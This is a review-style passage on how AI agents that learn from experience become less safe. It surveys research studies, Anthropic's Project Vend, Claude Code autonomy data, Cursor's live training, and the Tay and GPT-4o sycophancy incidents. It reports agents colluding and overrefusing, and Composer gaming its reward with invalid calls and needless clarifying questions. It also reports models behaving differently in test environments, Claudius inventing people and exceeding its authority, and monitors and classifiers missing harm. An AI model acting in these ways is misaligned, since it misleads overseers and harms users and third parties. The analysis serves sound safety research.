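| Harmful actions that followed past ratings | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Refusals to adopt outside code with hidden malicious parts (Qwen3-235B) | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Refusals of malicious coding requests, with the new workflow | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The fourth row had the largest improvement, but the agent still accepted almost a third of the malicious code. Shao and colleagues also proposed scanning every tool before an agent saves it and checking it again before reuse, but did not test this.

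### Whether harmless experience is enough

Adding memories also lengthens the prompt, which can itself weaken a model's performance. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from that of the memories' content. The agents first completed harmless tasks on realistic websites or in a simulated home and stored short lessons from them. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests. The agents' weights never changed, and their memories contained nothing harmful.

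All seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested carried out more harmful requests after this experience, on all three safety tests. For five of the models, the researchers also removed the memories and lengthened the standing instructions by the same amount. The table shows the share of 100 harmful web requests that each model carried out.

| Model | Before learning | With memories | Longer instructions, no memories |
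|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The memories raised the average by about 12 percentage points and the longer instructions by about 1. With only 100 requests, the change for any one model could be partly chance, particularly Claude's five-point change, but all the changes were in the same direction.

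The control is imperfect because GPT-4o lengthened the instructions by adding details, clarifications and constraints, which could have made the agents more careful. In the simulated home, two of the five models were safer with the longer instructions than they had been at the start. Irrelevant memories of the same length would have been a more neutral comparison. Still, this control provides much better evidence than simply comparing agents with and without memory.

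Zhao and colleagues had people read the cases in which memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories described how to do something, such as opening a container and placing an object inside. Harmless tasks rarely give an agent a reason to decline, so its memory contains many examples of acting but few of when to stop. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe.

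In some cases, however, the memories had mainly taught the agent to format its plan correctly. It had previously failed to carry out the harmful request because its plan was unusable. These cases made up 18% to 39% of the changes in the simulated home, depending on the model, and up to 17% on the web. Part of the measured loss of safety is therefore a gain in competence. Developers should separate this part from the rest, even though the harm to people is the same, because keeping an agent incompetent is not the right way to keep it safe.

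Safety declined early and never returned to its starting level. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B learned from harmless web tasks for more than 800 steps, and its share of unsafe responses on one test rose from about 52% to just over 55%, a small increase over so many steps.

### Learning to refuse too much

Agents in use also receive some harmful requests, so their memories may include refusals. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the harmless experience. Memories of carrying out the harmful tasks made the agent even less safe. When the memories included refusals, the rise in unsafe behaviour was much smaller, even if they also included examples of compliance. But the agent also began to refuse harmless tasks, so it completed fewer of them.

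An agent may apply a past refusal too widely. After refusing to help someone break into an account, for example, it may become reluctant to help anyone reset a password. Simply storing more refusals would make an agent safer partly by making it less useful, and users who find it unhelpful might switch to a product without that protection.

### Harm during ordinary requests

A learning agent can also cause harm when, unlike in these tests, nobody wants anything harmful. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. The agent completed tasks that rewarded it for being thorough or efficient, and it could change its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then stopped the learning and gave new tasks, which could be completed safely,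 to both the agent and a copy that had never learned.

One agent wrote a tool that should have removed private details automatically but did so only if the agent remembered to ask. Others were asked to combine information for one purpose and turned that request into a rule for every purpose. The learning agents failed on safety in 316 of 720 final tests (43.9%), while their twins failed in none. But Das and colleagues had rewritten the tests up to five times to find cases where only the learning agent failed, so this gap greatly overstates the usual difference.

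Across all 3,435 versions of the tests, including discarded ones, the learning agents failed 32.2% of the time and the twins 24.3%. These tests still came from a search for failures, so the difference in ordinary work could be smaller. On the final tests, learning also raised the share of tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2%, which gives developers a good reason to keep it.

Das and colleagues then built a monitor that read the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harm that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of the harm that came from tools. An agent's reasoning may look harmless when the agent calls a faulty tool, because the fault is in the tool's code. The newest model in the study, GPT-5.6 Luna, had the lowest failure rate on the final tests, at 30%.

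### When someone plants the experience

Users can deliberately mislead an agent that learns from them. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines a chatbot whose developer retrains it on ratings, and argues that users who can only rate its answers may still be able to change what it tells everyone else.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, put harmful tasks into the history of agents that write their own skills. They then erased everything except the skills and gave each agent harmless new tasks. In 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, the agent still did something harmful, in 13.1% of the new tasks on average. When the history contained only harmless tasks, the figure was 1.5%. That may be too low for some agents, because a smaller test of two combinations found a rate of 16% with no harmful tasks in the history.

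The 1.5% is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience was enough to make agents less safe, because they tested the agents on harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues used harmless ones. An agent can become more willing to obey a harmful request without becoming much more likely to cause harm on its own. Das and colleagues showed that harmless experience can also lead agents to cause harm on their own, but they had to search for these failures.

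### Experience that tips a group

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argued in *Alignment Tipping Process* that experience can overturn an agent's training quite suddenly. In their first test, a model could answer mathematics problems directly or use a coding tool for an extra penalty of 0.5 points. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, so the tool was worth using only if it raised the chance of success by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem or 10 on a hard one.

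Han and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use the tool when appropriate, then showed it up to five easy problems before each test on hard ones. After five easy problems, the share of hard problems on which it used the tool fell from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 45%. The model without the extra training also used the tool less, but its accuracy fell only from 55% to 50%. "Misalignment" is a strong word for this failure of robustness, in which the model learned something true about easy problems and applied it to hard ones.

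The second test more closely resembles misconduct. In each of three rounds, eight agents chose simultaneously whether to collude, then saw everyone's choices and results. If enough agents colluded, the colluders' money grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the others lost nothing. When success needed two or four colluders, early success encouraged others to join, even after the agents had been trained against collusion. In one game, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight. When success needed six or eight, early failures discouraged collusion, and it often almost disappeared.

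Experience does not always make agents worse. It pushed them towards whatever had worked, so when collusion failed, it pushed them towards good behaviour. A company that wants its agents to stay honest must ensure that dishonesty keeps failing, and one early success may undo much of the training.

In a third test, groups of agents bargained for six rounds over a shared value. Some were supposed to push it up and others to push it down. Untrained models increasingly moved in the wrong direction, but a model that Han and colleagues had trained for its role kept to that role. This shows that training before release can hold up in some settings. All three tests were short and kept the history in the context window, so they are weak evidence about what happens over months of use.

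### Losing old abilities

An agent can also become worse at work it used to do well. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in workflows, skills, weights and memory. In one experiment, software started with a workflow for simple customer-service requests and kept rewriting it to handle complex ones. It tended to add another check after each failure, and the checks accumulated until the workflow rejected valid actions and abandoned requests it could have completed.

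An agent with a library of skills can lose abilities in a simpler way, by deleting the skills it has used least when the library is full. An agent that moves from geometry to number theory stops using its geometry skills, then deletes them to make room.

Yu and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty for changing whatever supported earlier tasks. The agent chooses its new state *R* to minimise

L(R) + λ · Ω(R, R₀)

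where L measures its errors on the new tasks, Ω measures how much the change from the old state R₀ disturbs earlier abilities, and λ sets how much that matters. For weights, Ω is half the sum of Fᵢ · (change in weight *i*)², where Fᵢ is an estimate of how important the weight was for earlier tasks.

Suppose a model has two weights, the first with an importance of 9 for earlier tasks and the second with an importance of 0. If changing either weight by *d* improves the new task by *d* − *d*²/2, ordinary training increases both by 1. With λ set to 1, the penalty limits the first increase to 0.1 and leaves the second at 1. The damage to earlier tasks falls from 4.5 to 0.045, while the model keeps about 60% of the improvement on the new task.

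Real gains were smaller. The table compares agents with and without the method after the same amount of learning, so it doesn't show how much ability they had lost since they started.

| What changed | Test after learning | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Simple customer-service tasks | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Complex customer-service tasks | 23.9% | 33.4% |
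| Skills (GPT-4o mini) | Algebra | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Weights (Qwen3-0.6B) | Anatomy questions | 29.4% | 30.5% |

Across all the tests with changing weights, the method improved results by 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points. The models were small and learned only three medical subjects in sequence. Yu and colleagues did not test safety. In principle, a developer could treat refusing harmful requests as an earlier ability and protect it in the same way. But the over-refusal that Zhao and colleagues found suggests that the developer would also have to protect helpfulness.

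### What the designs can separate

These experiments differ in how well they isolate the effect of learning. A "step" in the table ranges from a short exchange to a round of retraining, so the step counts are only a rough guide to length.

| Study | How long the agents learned | Control for extra context | Test of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Several rounds of retraining | Not needed, since the weights changed | Tried prevention, not repair |
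| Pan and colleagues | 5 revisions | Varied how much history each copy saw | None |
| Shao and colleagues | 3 to 200 steps | Compared with no memory, not with equal length | Added warnings or safety training |
| Han and colleagues | 3 to 6 rounds | Partial: success and failure had opposite effects | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Up to more than 800 steps | Yes, with instructions of equal length | Found no natural recovery |
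| Yu and colleagues | 3 subjects in sequence for skills and weights | Compared two ways of learning | Tried prevention, not repair |
| Mao and colleagues | 18 tasks | Compared harmful with harmless history | Withdrew skills linked to harm |
| Das and colleagues | 5 tasks | Twin agent without learning | None |

The test by Mao and colleagues comes closest to measuring recovery. Their system checks each new skill, removes parts that look unsafe, and withdraws a skill if harm follows its use. In one agent, this reduced harm on new tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of harmless tasks it completed also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version, which first suspends a doubtful skill and can restore it, had 5.3% harm and 52.0% completion. When the researchers turned off permanent withdrawal, the agent loaded unsafe skills twice as often. They measured the combined result, not whether the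 agent later relearned a particular withdrawn skill.

To test whether a repair lasts, researchers could let an agent learn a known fault, remove the fault, return the agent to the kind of work that taught it the fault, and check whether the fault comes back. Testing immediately after the repair would show only that it had worked initially.

### Evidence about weights that keep changing

Most of these results come from models with fixed weights and growing collections of text, so they apply better to the agents now in use than to agents whose weights change every day. Williams and colleagues changed the weights repeatedly, but with simulated users. Shao and colleagues tested models that had generated their own training tasks, and Yu and colleagues used exam questions with known answers. Das and colleagues point to earlier research in which ordinary, harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's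 safeguards. If a model becomes less safe after self-training, the cause might therefore be further training of any kind rather than learning from experience.

An informative experiment would need at least three copies of the same model. The first would do real or realistic work and update its weights from the results. The second would do the same work without updating. The third would receive the same number of updates as the first, from data that its developer had chosen and checked. Comparing the first two would show the effect of changing the weights. Comparing the first and third would show whether training on the agent's own experience was worse than training on the checked data.

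The researchers would save each copy regularly and test the saved versions with learning turned off. They would need about 2,300 tests of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful behaviour from 1% to 2%. They would also need several independent runs, because an incident like the unreasonable refund may happen in only some of them. The test users would need histories and vulnerabilities like those of the people the agent serves, because a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained could behave well with almost everyone and so pass tests on an average user.

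If a model learned from varied use for months and its rate of harm stayed as low as that of an unchanged copy, including among vulnerable users, the experiment would provide good evidence that continual learning need not erode safety. Companies that already retrain models on live use, such as Cursor, are best placed to run such an experiment because they have the usage records and earlier versions of the model.

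## What has been observed of agents in everyday use

Some companies have decided in advance what to record and then observed their agents doing real work for people. Few of these studies have a control group, so what caused their findings is often uncertain.

### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* took the idea of Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business, into a real office. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop at the company's San Francisco headquarters under the name Claudius. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with customers over Slack. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesaler. Claudius had tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not have fitted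 in the context window.

Claudius was told to make a profit, but the shop lost money. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One light-hearted request for a cube had set off a craze for heavy metal objects. Claudius quoted prices for them without doing any research, and the shop's steepest loss came from buying a lot of cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

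One employee asked why Claudius gave staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then described a meeting with them that never happened, where it supposedly learned that its belief that it was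 human was an April Fool's joke. It told employees this story and then resumed its normal work.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how it ended. Claudius had discovered some of the deceptions in its set-up, for example that its "email" was really Slack.

Claudius did some things well. It quickly found suppliers of unusual products and took up a suggestion to sell by pre-order. It also refused requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances, although employees tried hard to get them.

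### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's follow-up report in December, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much more successful business. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older model, and Claudius got a database of customers and orders, a proper web browser, and a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for purchases itself, so a person had to check every order. The business now rarely had a week with a loss, and Claudius opened shops in New York and London.

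One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

Supervision by another AI agent was less successful. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash approved 89% of the requests for leniency and tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents chatted for hours, and their messages became increasingly grandiose until they were writing about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite its manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.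 A third agent did better with a separate job, designing T-shirts and other merchandise.

It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting the system throughout and the employees buying from Claudius grew tired of pressing it for deals.

### Length, breadth and eagerness to please

Anthropic suspects that many of the failures came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This is a good explanation of the discounts and free cubes. A shopkeeper that cannot say no will give things away in its first hour, even if it sells only crisps, so these failures do not require a long run or a broad job.

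Length probably mattered more when Claudius went back to discount codes after promising to drop them. It could see only part of its own history, and Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of the first phase. But Claudius may have remembered the plan and given in to the next customer anyway, out of eagerness to please. Length played a clearer part in the all-night conversations. Each message copied the tone of the one before and intensified it, much as the models in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues built on their own earlier errors, and a ten-message exchange would not have escalated as far.

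The failures in the second phase best show how broad the agents' work was. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay was below California's minimum wage. Claudius also ran a vote to name the manager agent. An employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted one way, and Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was now the real chief executive.

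Someone testing a snack-shop agent would probably not have thought to include onion futures. The agent could also break employment law because, unlike an ordinary vending machine, it could offer people jobs. By then, better tools and newer models had fixed the routine work, so most of the remaining problems were the unforeseen cases that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument predicts. To separate the three causes properly, Anthropic would have to make the same requests on the first day and the thirtieth, and compare models with different training.

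### Shops open to strangers

Anthropic also lent the system to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters tested the set-ups from both phases. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), they persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. Journalists looking for a story are not typical customers, but any agent that deals with the public will encounter a few people who try to manipulate it.

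Anthropic's published account ends with the second phase, but Andon Labs has since continued with shops of its own. Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026, with an AI agent managing human employees. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the first dismissal that August. A wrongful dismissal mainly harms the employee, whereas a mispriced drink costs the shop a dollar or two.

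The shop does not seem to have been a commercial success. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises a local news report from September, describes it as having no customers and losing money fast. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no purpose in it beyond marketing for Andon Labs. A café in Stockholm, where Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona the lease, a budget and full control, had a better start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a favourable account of its first two weeks. Neither result is strong evidence of the agents' skill as managers, because new shops often lose money under human managers too, and curiosity about an AI-run café may have brought in many of its first customers.

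### How long people leave agents alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found from millions of interactions with its models that most agents work in much shorter stretches than a month of running a shop. The study drew on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow a whole session from start to finish. It also used a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Anthropic could see these calls only one at a time, because it has no reliable way to link them into sessions.

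In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell slightly while the number of users doubled.

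The rise did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that people were also trusting the agent more or giving it bigger jobs. It also concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Data from the company's own staff offer some support for this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the agent's model improved during those months, and Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, so this is modest evidence that the extra autonomy was safe.

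By default, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action. Users could turn this off, and those who had used the product more did so more often.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how users supervise the agent. On this reading, beginners seldom need to interrupt because they check every step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but the higher interruption rate could have other causes. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, on which more goes wrong. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Interruptions reflect only the problems users noticed, and judging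 safety requires knowing how many they missed.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of these stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. This is useful for an agent that has to fill gaps in vague instructions, although the study cannot show whether it asked at the right moments.

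### Which actions nobody can undo

Of the tool calls made by other companies' agents, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of emailing a customer, so most irreversible actions are probably harmless.

A small share of actions can still affect a large share of long runs. If irreversible actions were spread randomly across tool calls, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They almost certainly aren't, since an agent that answers customers sends emails all day, while one that edits code on a private copy may never do anything permanent. Anthropic cannot link these calls into sessions, so it cannot say how many runs include an irreversible action.

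People were also less involved in harder work. They had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result before they use it. Medicine, finance and other fields each made up a few per cent at most, so the low average risk is weak evidence of how agents will perform in those fields.

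### Supervisors get tired too

Six months later, Anthropic published figures that reflect less well on human supervision. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off. But when the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time.

Approving 97% of requests would be correct if 97% were safe, so Anthropic tested directly whether people were paying attention. It had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once per session, replace the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers were not risking their own projects and were probably less careful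 than they would be at work. Even so, the drop suggests that long tasks make the person supervising less reliable, as well as the agent.

Anthropic responded by having a separate classifier check each action and block any that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands and did equally well early and late in a session. This "auto mode" became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

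The evidence from real use is less clear. Anthropic searched sessions that its safety system had already flagged for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rates across all sessions must be far lower. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and auto mode could have changed which sessions were flagged. Business customers who adopted auto mode reportedly submit about 25% more code changes for review, but they may have been more productive already, and the number of changes does not measure their quality.

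Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that people cannot stay attentive when they have to keep approving steps, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. Anthropic gains when customers leave its agents running for longer, and it designed most of the tests whose results support doing so.

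Research on other developers' agents is narrower. Anthropic's February study cites Yang and others (2025), who found that people used the AI company Perplexity's products mostly for productivity and learning, and Sarkar (2025), who found that experienced programmers were more likely to accept code written by agents. Sarkar's result is consistent with the shift towards trust in Claude Code. Neither paper reports a rate of harm to compare with Anthropic's.

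### Training on live users

Cursor, the code-editor company, has gone further than most in letting its models learn from their users. It began with Tab, its code-suggestion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that the company needed only one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next round of training.

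They illustrate the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion is worth on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had a fifth fewer to read. This is a real benefit from learning in use, though in a model with one small job.

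*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits programs. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version, turns their responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs a set of tests to check that the new version is not seriously worse. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it, which can happen as often as every five hours. Composer therefore comes closer than most products to a general agent whose weights keep changing with experience, although its work is limited to software.

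In a comparison run with users, code the agent wrote was 2.28% more likely to stay in the project, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Because these measures are close to what the training rewards, they are better evidence that the training works than that users benefited in ways nobody measured.

Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor had been discarding any example that contained an invalid call. It resembles how Tab shows nothing when it is unsure, except that Cursor had not meant to give Composer that option. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

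The second trick Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Some questions are welcome, as Ji and colleagues' experiment with vague instructions suggests, but the flaw in the reward meant that Composer always had a reason to ask more. In a single conversation, this would probably have looked like care. Staff monitoring the model noticed that it was editing less and less, and they changed the reward.

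Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because users who need working code will complain. Each trick is then effectively a bug report. They add that this depends on the reward capturing what users really want. Users soon notice an agent that never edits anything, but they are much slower to notice a security flaw, and the people harmed by the flattering chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained did not complain. Live training can also spread bad behaviour quickly. At one round every five hours, the 34 rounds that made flattery the majority in the earlier example would take about a week.

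Training only in simulation would not avoid the problem. In May 2026, Cursor reported that Composer 2.5 had found unexpected ways to cheat on artificial training tasks. Simulated tests can also mislead. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who works on the model, says that it can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in the two. Watching real use avoids that error, but it means that real users encounter the faults first.

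Cursor wants to train Composer on longer tasks. Most feedback now arrives within an hour of an edit. If Composer worked alone for six hours, a newer version could replace it before the user gave feedback. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from an older version makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. They are also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would give Cursor more models to check.

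### What usage figures miss

Users change which jobs they give an agent as they learn what it can do, so its overall failure rate can rise even as it improves. For example, a new version might fail half as often on both easy and hard jobs, yet fail more often overall because users give it a much larger share of hard ones.

| | Failures on easy jobs | Failures on hard jobs | Share of jobs that are hard | Overall failures |
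|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2% | 20% | 10% | 3.8% |
| New version | 1% | 10% | 50% | 5.5% |

An agent's record can also improve without any change in the agent, if users stop asking for work it does badly. Companies can correct for this by reporting results separately for each kind of task, as long as they can tell easy tasks from hard ones.

Failures that nobody notices are harder to correct for. A user interrupts an agent only when something looks wrong, and a model that reads the session afterwards has much the same evidence. Neither would catch the script in Froger and colleagues' experiment that fetched 130 contacts and silently ignored the rest. Cursor's record of whether an edit stays in the project is an improvement because it covers what happens later, but an undiscovered flaw stays in the project too. The figures also leave out people outside the conversation, such as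 a supplier who receives the wrong order from an agent and has no way to rate it.

A company could estimate how common these quiet failures are by choosing finished jobs at random and having someone inspect the results a month later. That is expensive and requires the users' consent. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying records in the autonomy study, so they relied on Claude to classify them.

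### What developers disclose about safety tests

Outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies choose to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) collects public information about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It has eight safety entries for each agent, including how its developer tests it, whether outsiders have tested it and whether it runs in a sealed environment. Of these 240 entries, 135 were empty. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23 agents.

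Safety entries were empty most often for agents that companies build into their business systems (66%), followed by agents that operate a web browser (60%) and chat assistants (44%). Many of the business agents start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with nobody watching. Browser agents also give users few chances to step in. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that work autonomously had none.

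Developers who do publish tests usually publish them for the underlying model. Only four agents had safety reports of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* lists thirteen agents with the highest levels of autonomy, so nine of those had no such report. In University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer objects that critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from its model. The experiments by Shao and colleagues support this objection, since a memory of past successes or a new workflow made agents less safe while their models stayed the same.

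Responsibility is also divided. Most of the 30 agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A second company builds the agent, and a customer may then configure it and connect it to their own data. Each party can reasonably expect one of the others to have tested the combined system.

A company may have run a test even if its entry is empty, because Staufer and colleagues used only public information, did no testing themselves, and may have missed documents in some languages. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, and its developer also published much of the available data on how agents are used. Outsiders therefore learn about agents at work disproportionately from a company that discloses more than most, and there is no good reason to assume that other agents behave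 the same way.

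## What incident reports show

Some failures become public because someone outside the company sees the damage or the developer decides to describe it. Ordinary engineering, such as limited permissions, backups and separate test systems, would have prevented the harm in some of the best-known cases, as people often point out, but this is only partly true of others.

### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American woman and was meant to entertain anyone who wrote to it. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, within hours Tay was repeating users' abuse, and it then began writing racist and political posts of its own. Microsoft shut it down within a day and blamed a coordinated effort by some users. The posts were public, so the problem was visible without an investigation. They mainly harmed the people they insulted.

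The chatbot Tay is the standard example of an agent that learned bad behaviour from its users. Some of its abusive posts required no learning, because it was only repeating what people typed. The posts that Tay composed itself are better evidence that it learned from users, though it is unclear what it stored. Its breadth also mattered, because it would discuss almost any subject with any stranger, but long tasks played no part.

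Before Tay, Microsoft had released a similar chatbot, Xiaoice, in China in 2014. Santa Clara University notes that Xiaoice had millions of users and that some reporters called it the "kinder" of the two. A design that had worked with one group of people failed with another, which is a distribution shift, although the two chatbots also differed in language and platform. Microsoft wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that it had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked the type used against Tay.

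Ordinary precautions would have prevented much of the harm. Microsoft could have stopped Tay from repeating users' words, or had a person check new material before Tay used it. But checking would have slowed the learning that was part of Tay's appeal, and a filter has to recognise insults that users invent to get past it.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users had asked only for ordinary help and advice.

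ChatGPT became flattering through a developer's update, not continuous learning. OpenAI had collected feedback, trained a new version, tested it and released it to everyone, and the weights then stayed fixed. The update was one of several in the year since GPT-4o's launch. Users' reactions had still shaped the new version, so the incident shows the feedback loop from the earlier flattery example working slowly, with people in charge of each round.

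Training rewarded answers according to several signals, and the GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

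The new version went through several checks before release.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of them tracked flattery |
| Safety tests | No reason found to stop | They mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | People often like flattery |
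| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial |

The user trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' approval, which flattery can raise.

OpenAI finished releasing the flattering version on Friday 25 April and monitored its use over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The flattering version was in general use for less than a week, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

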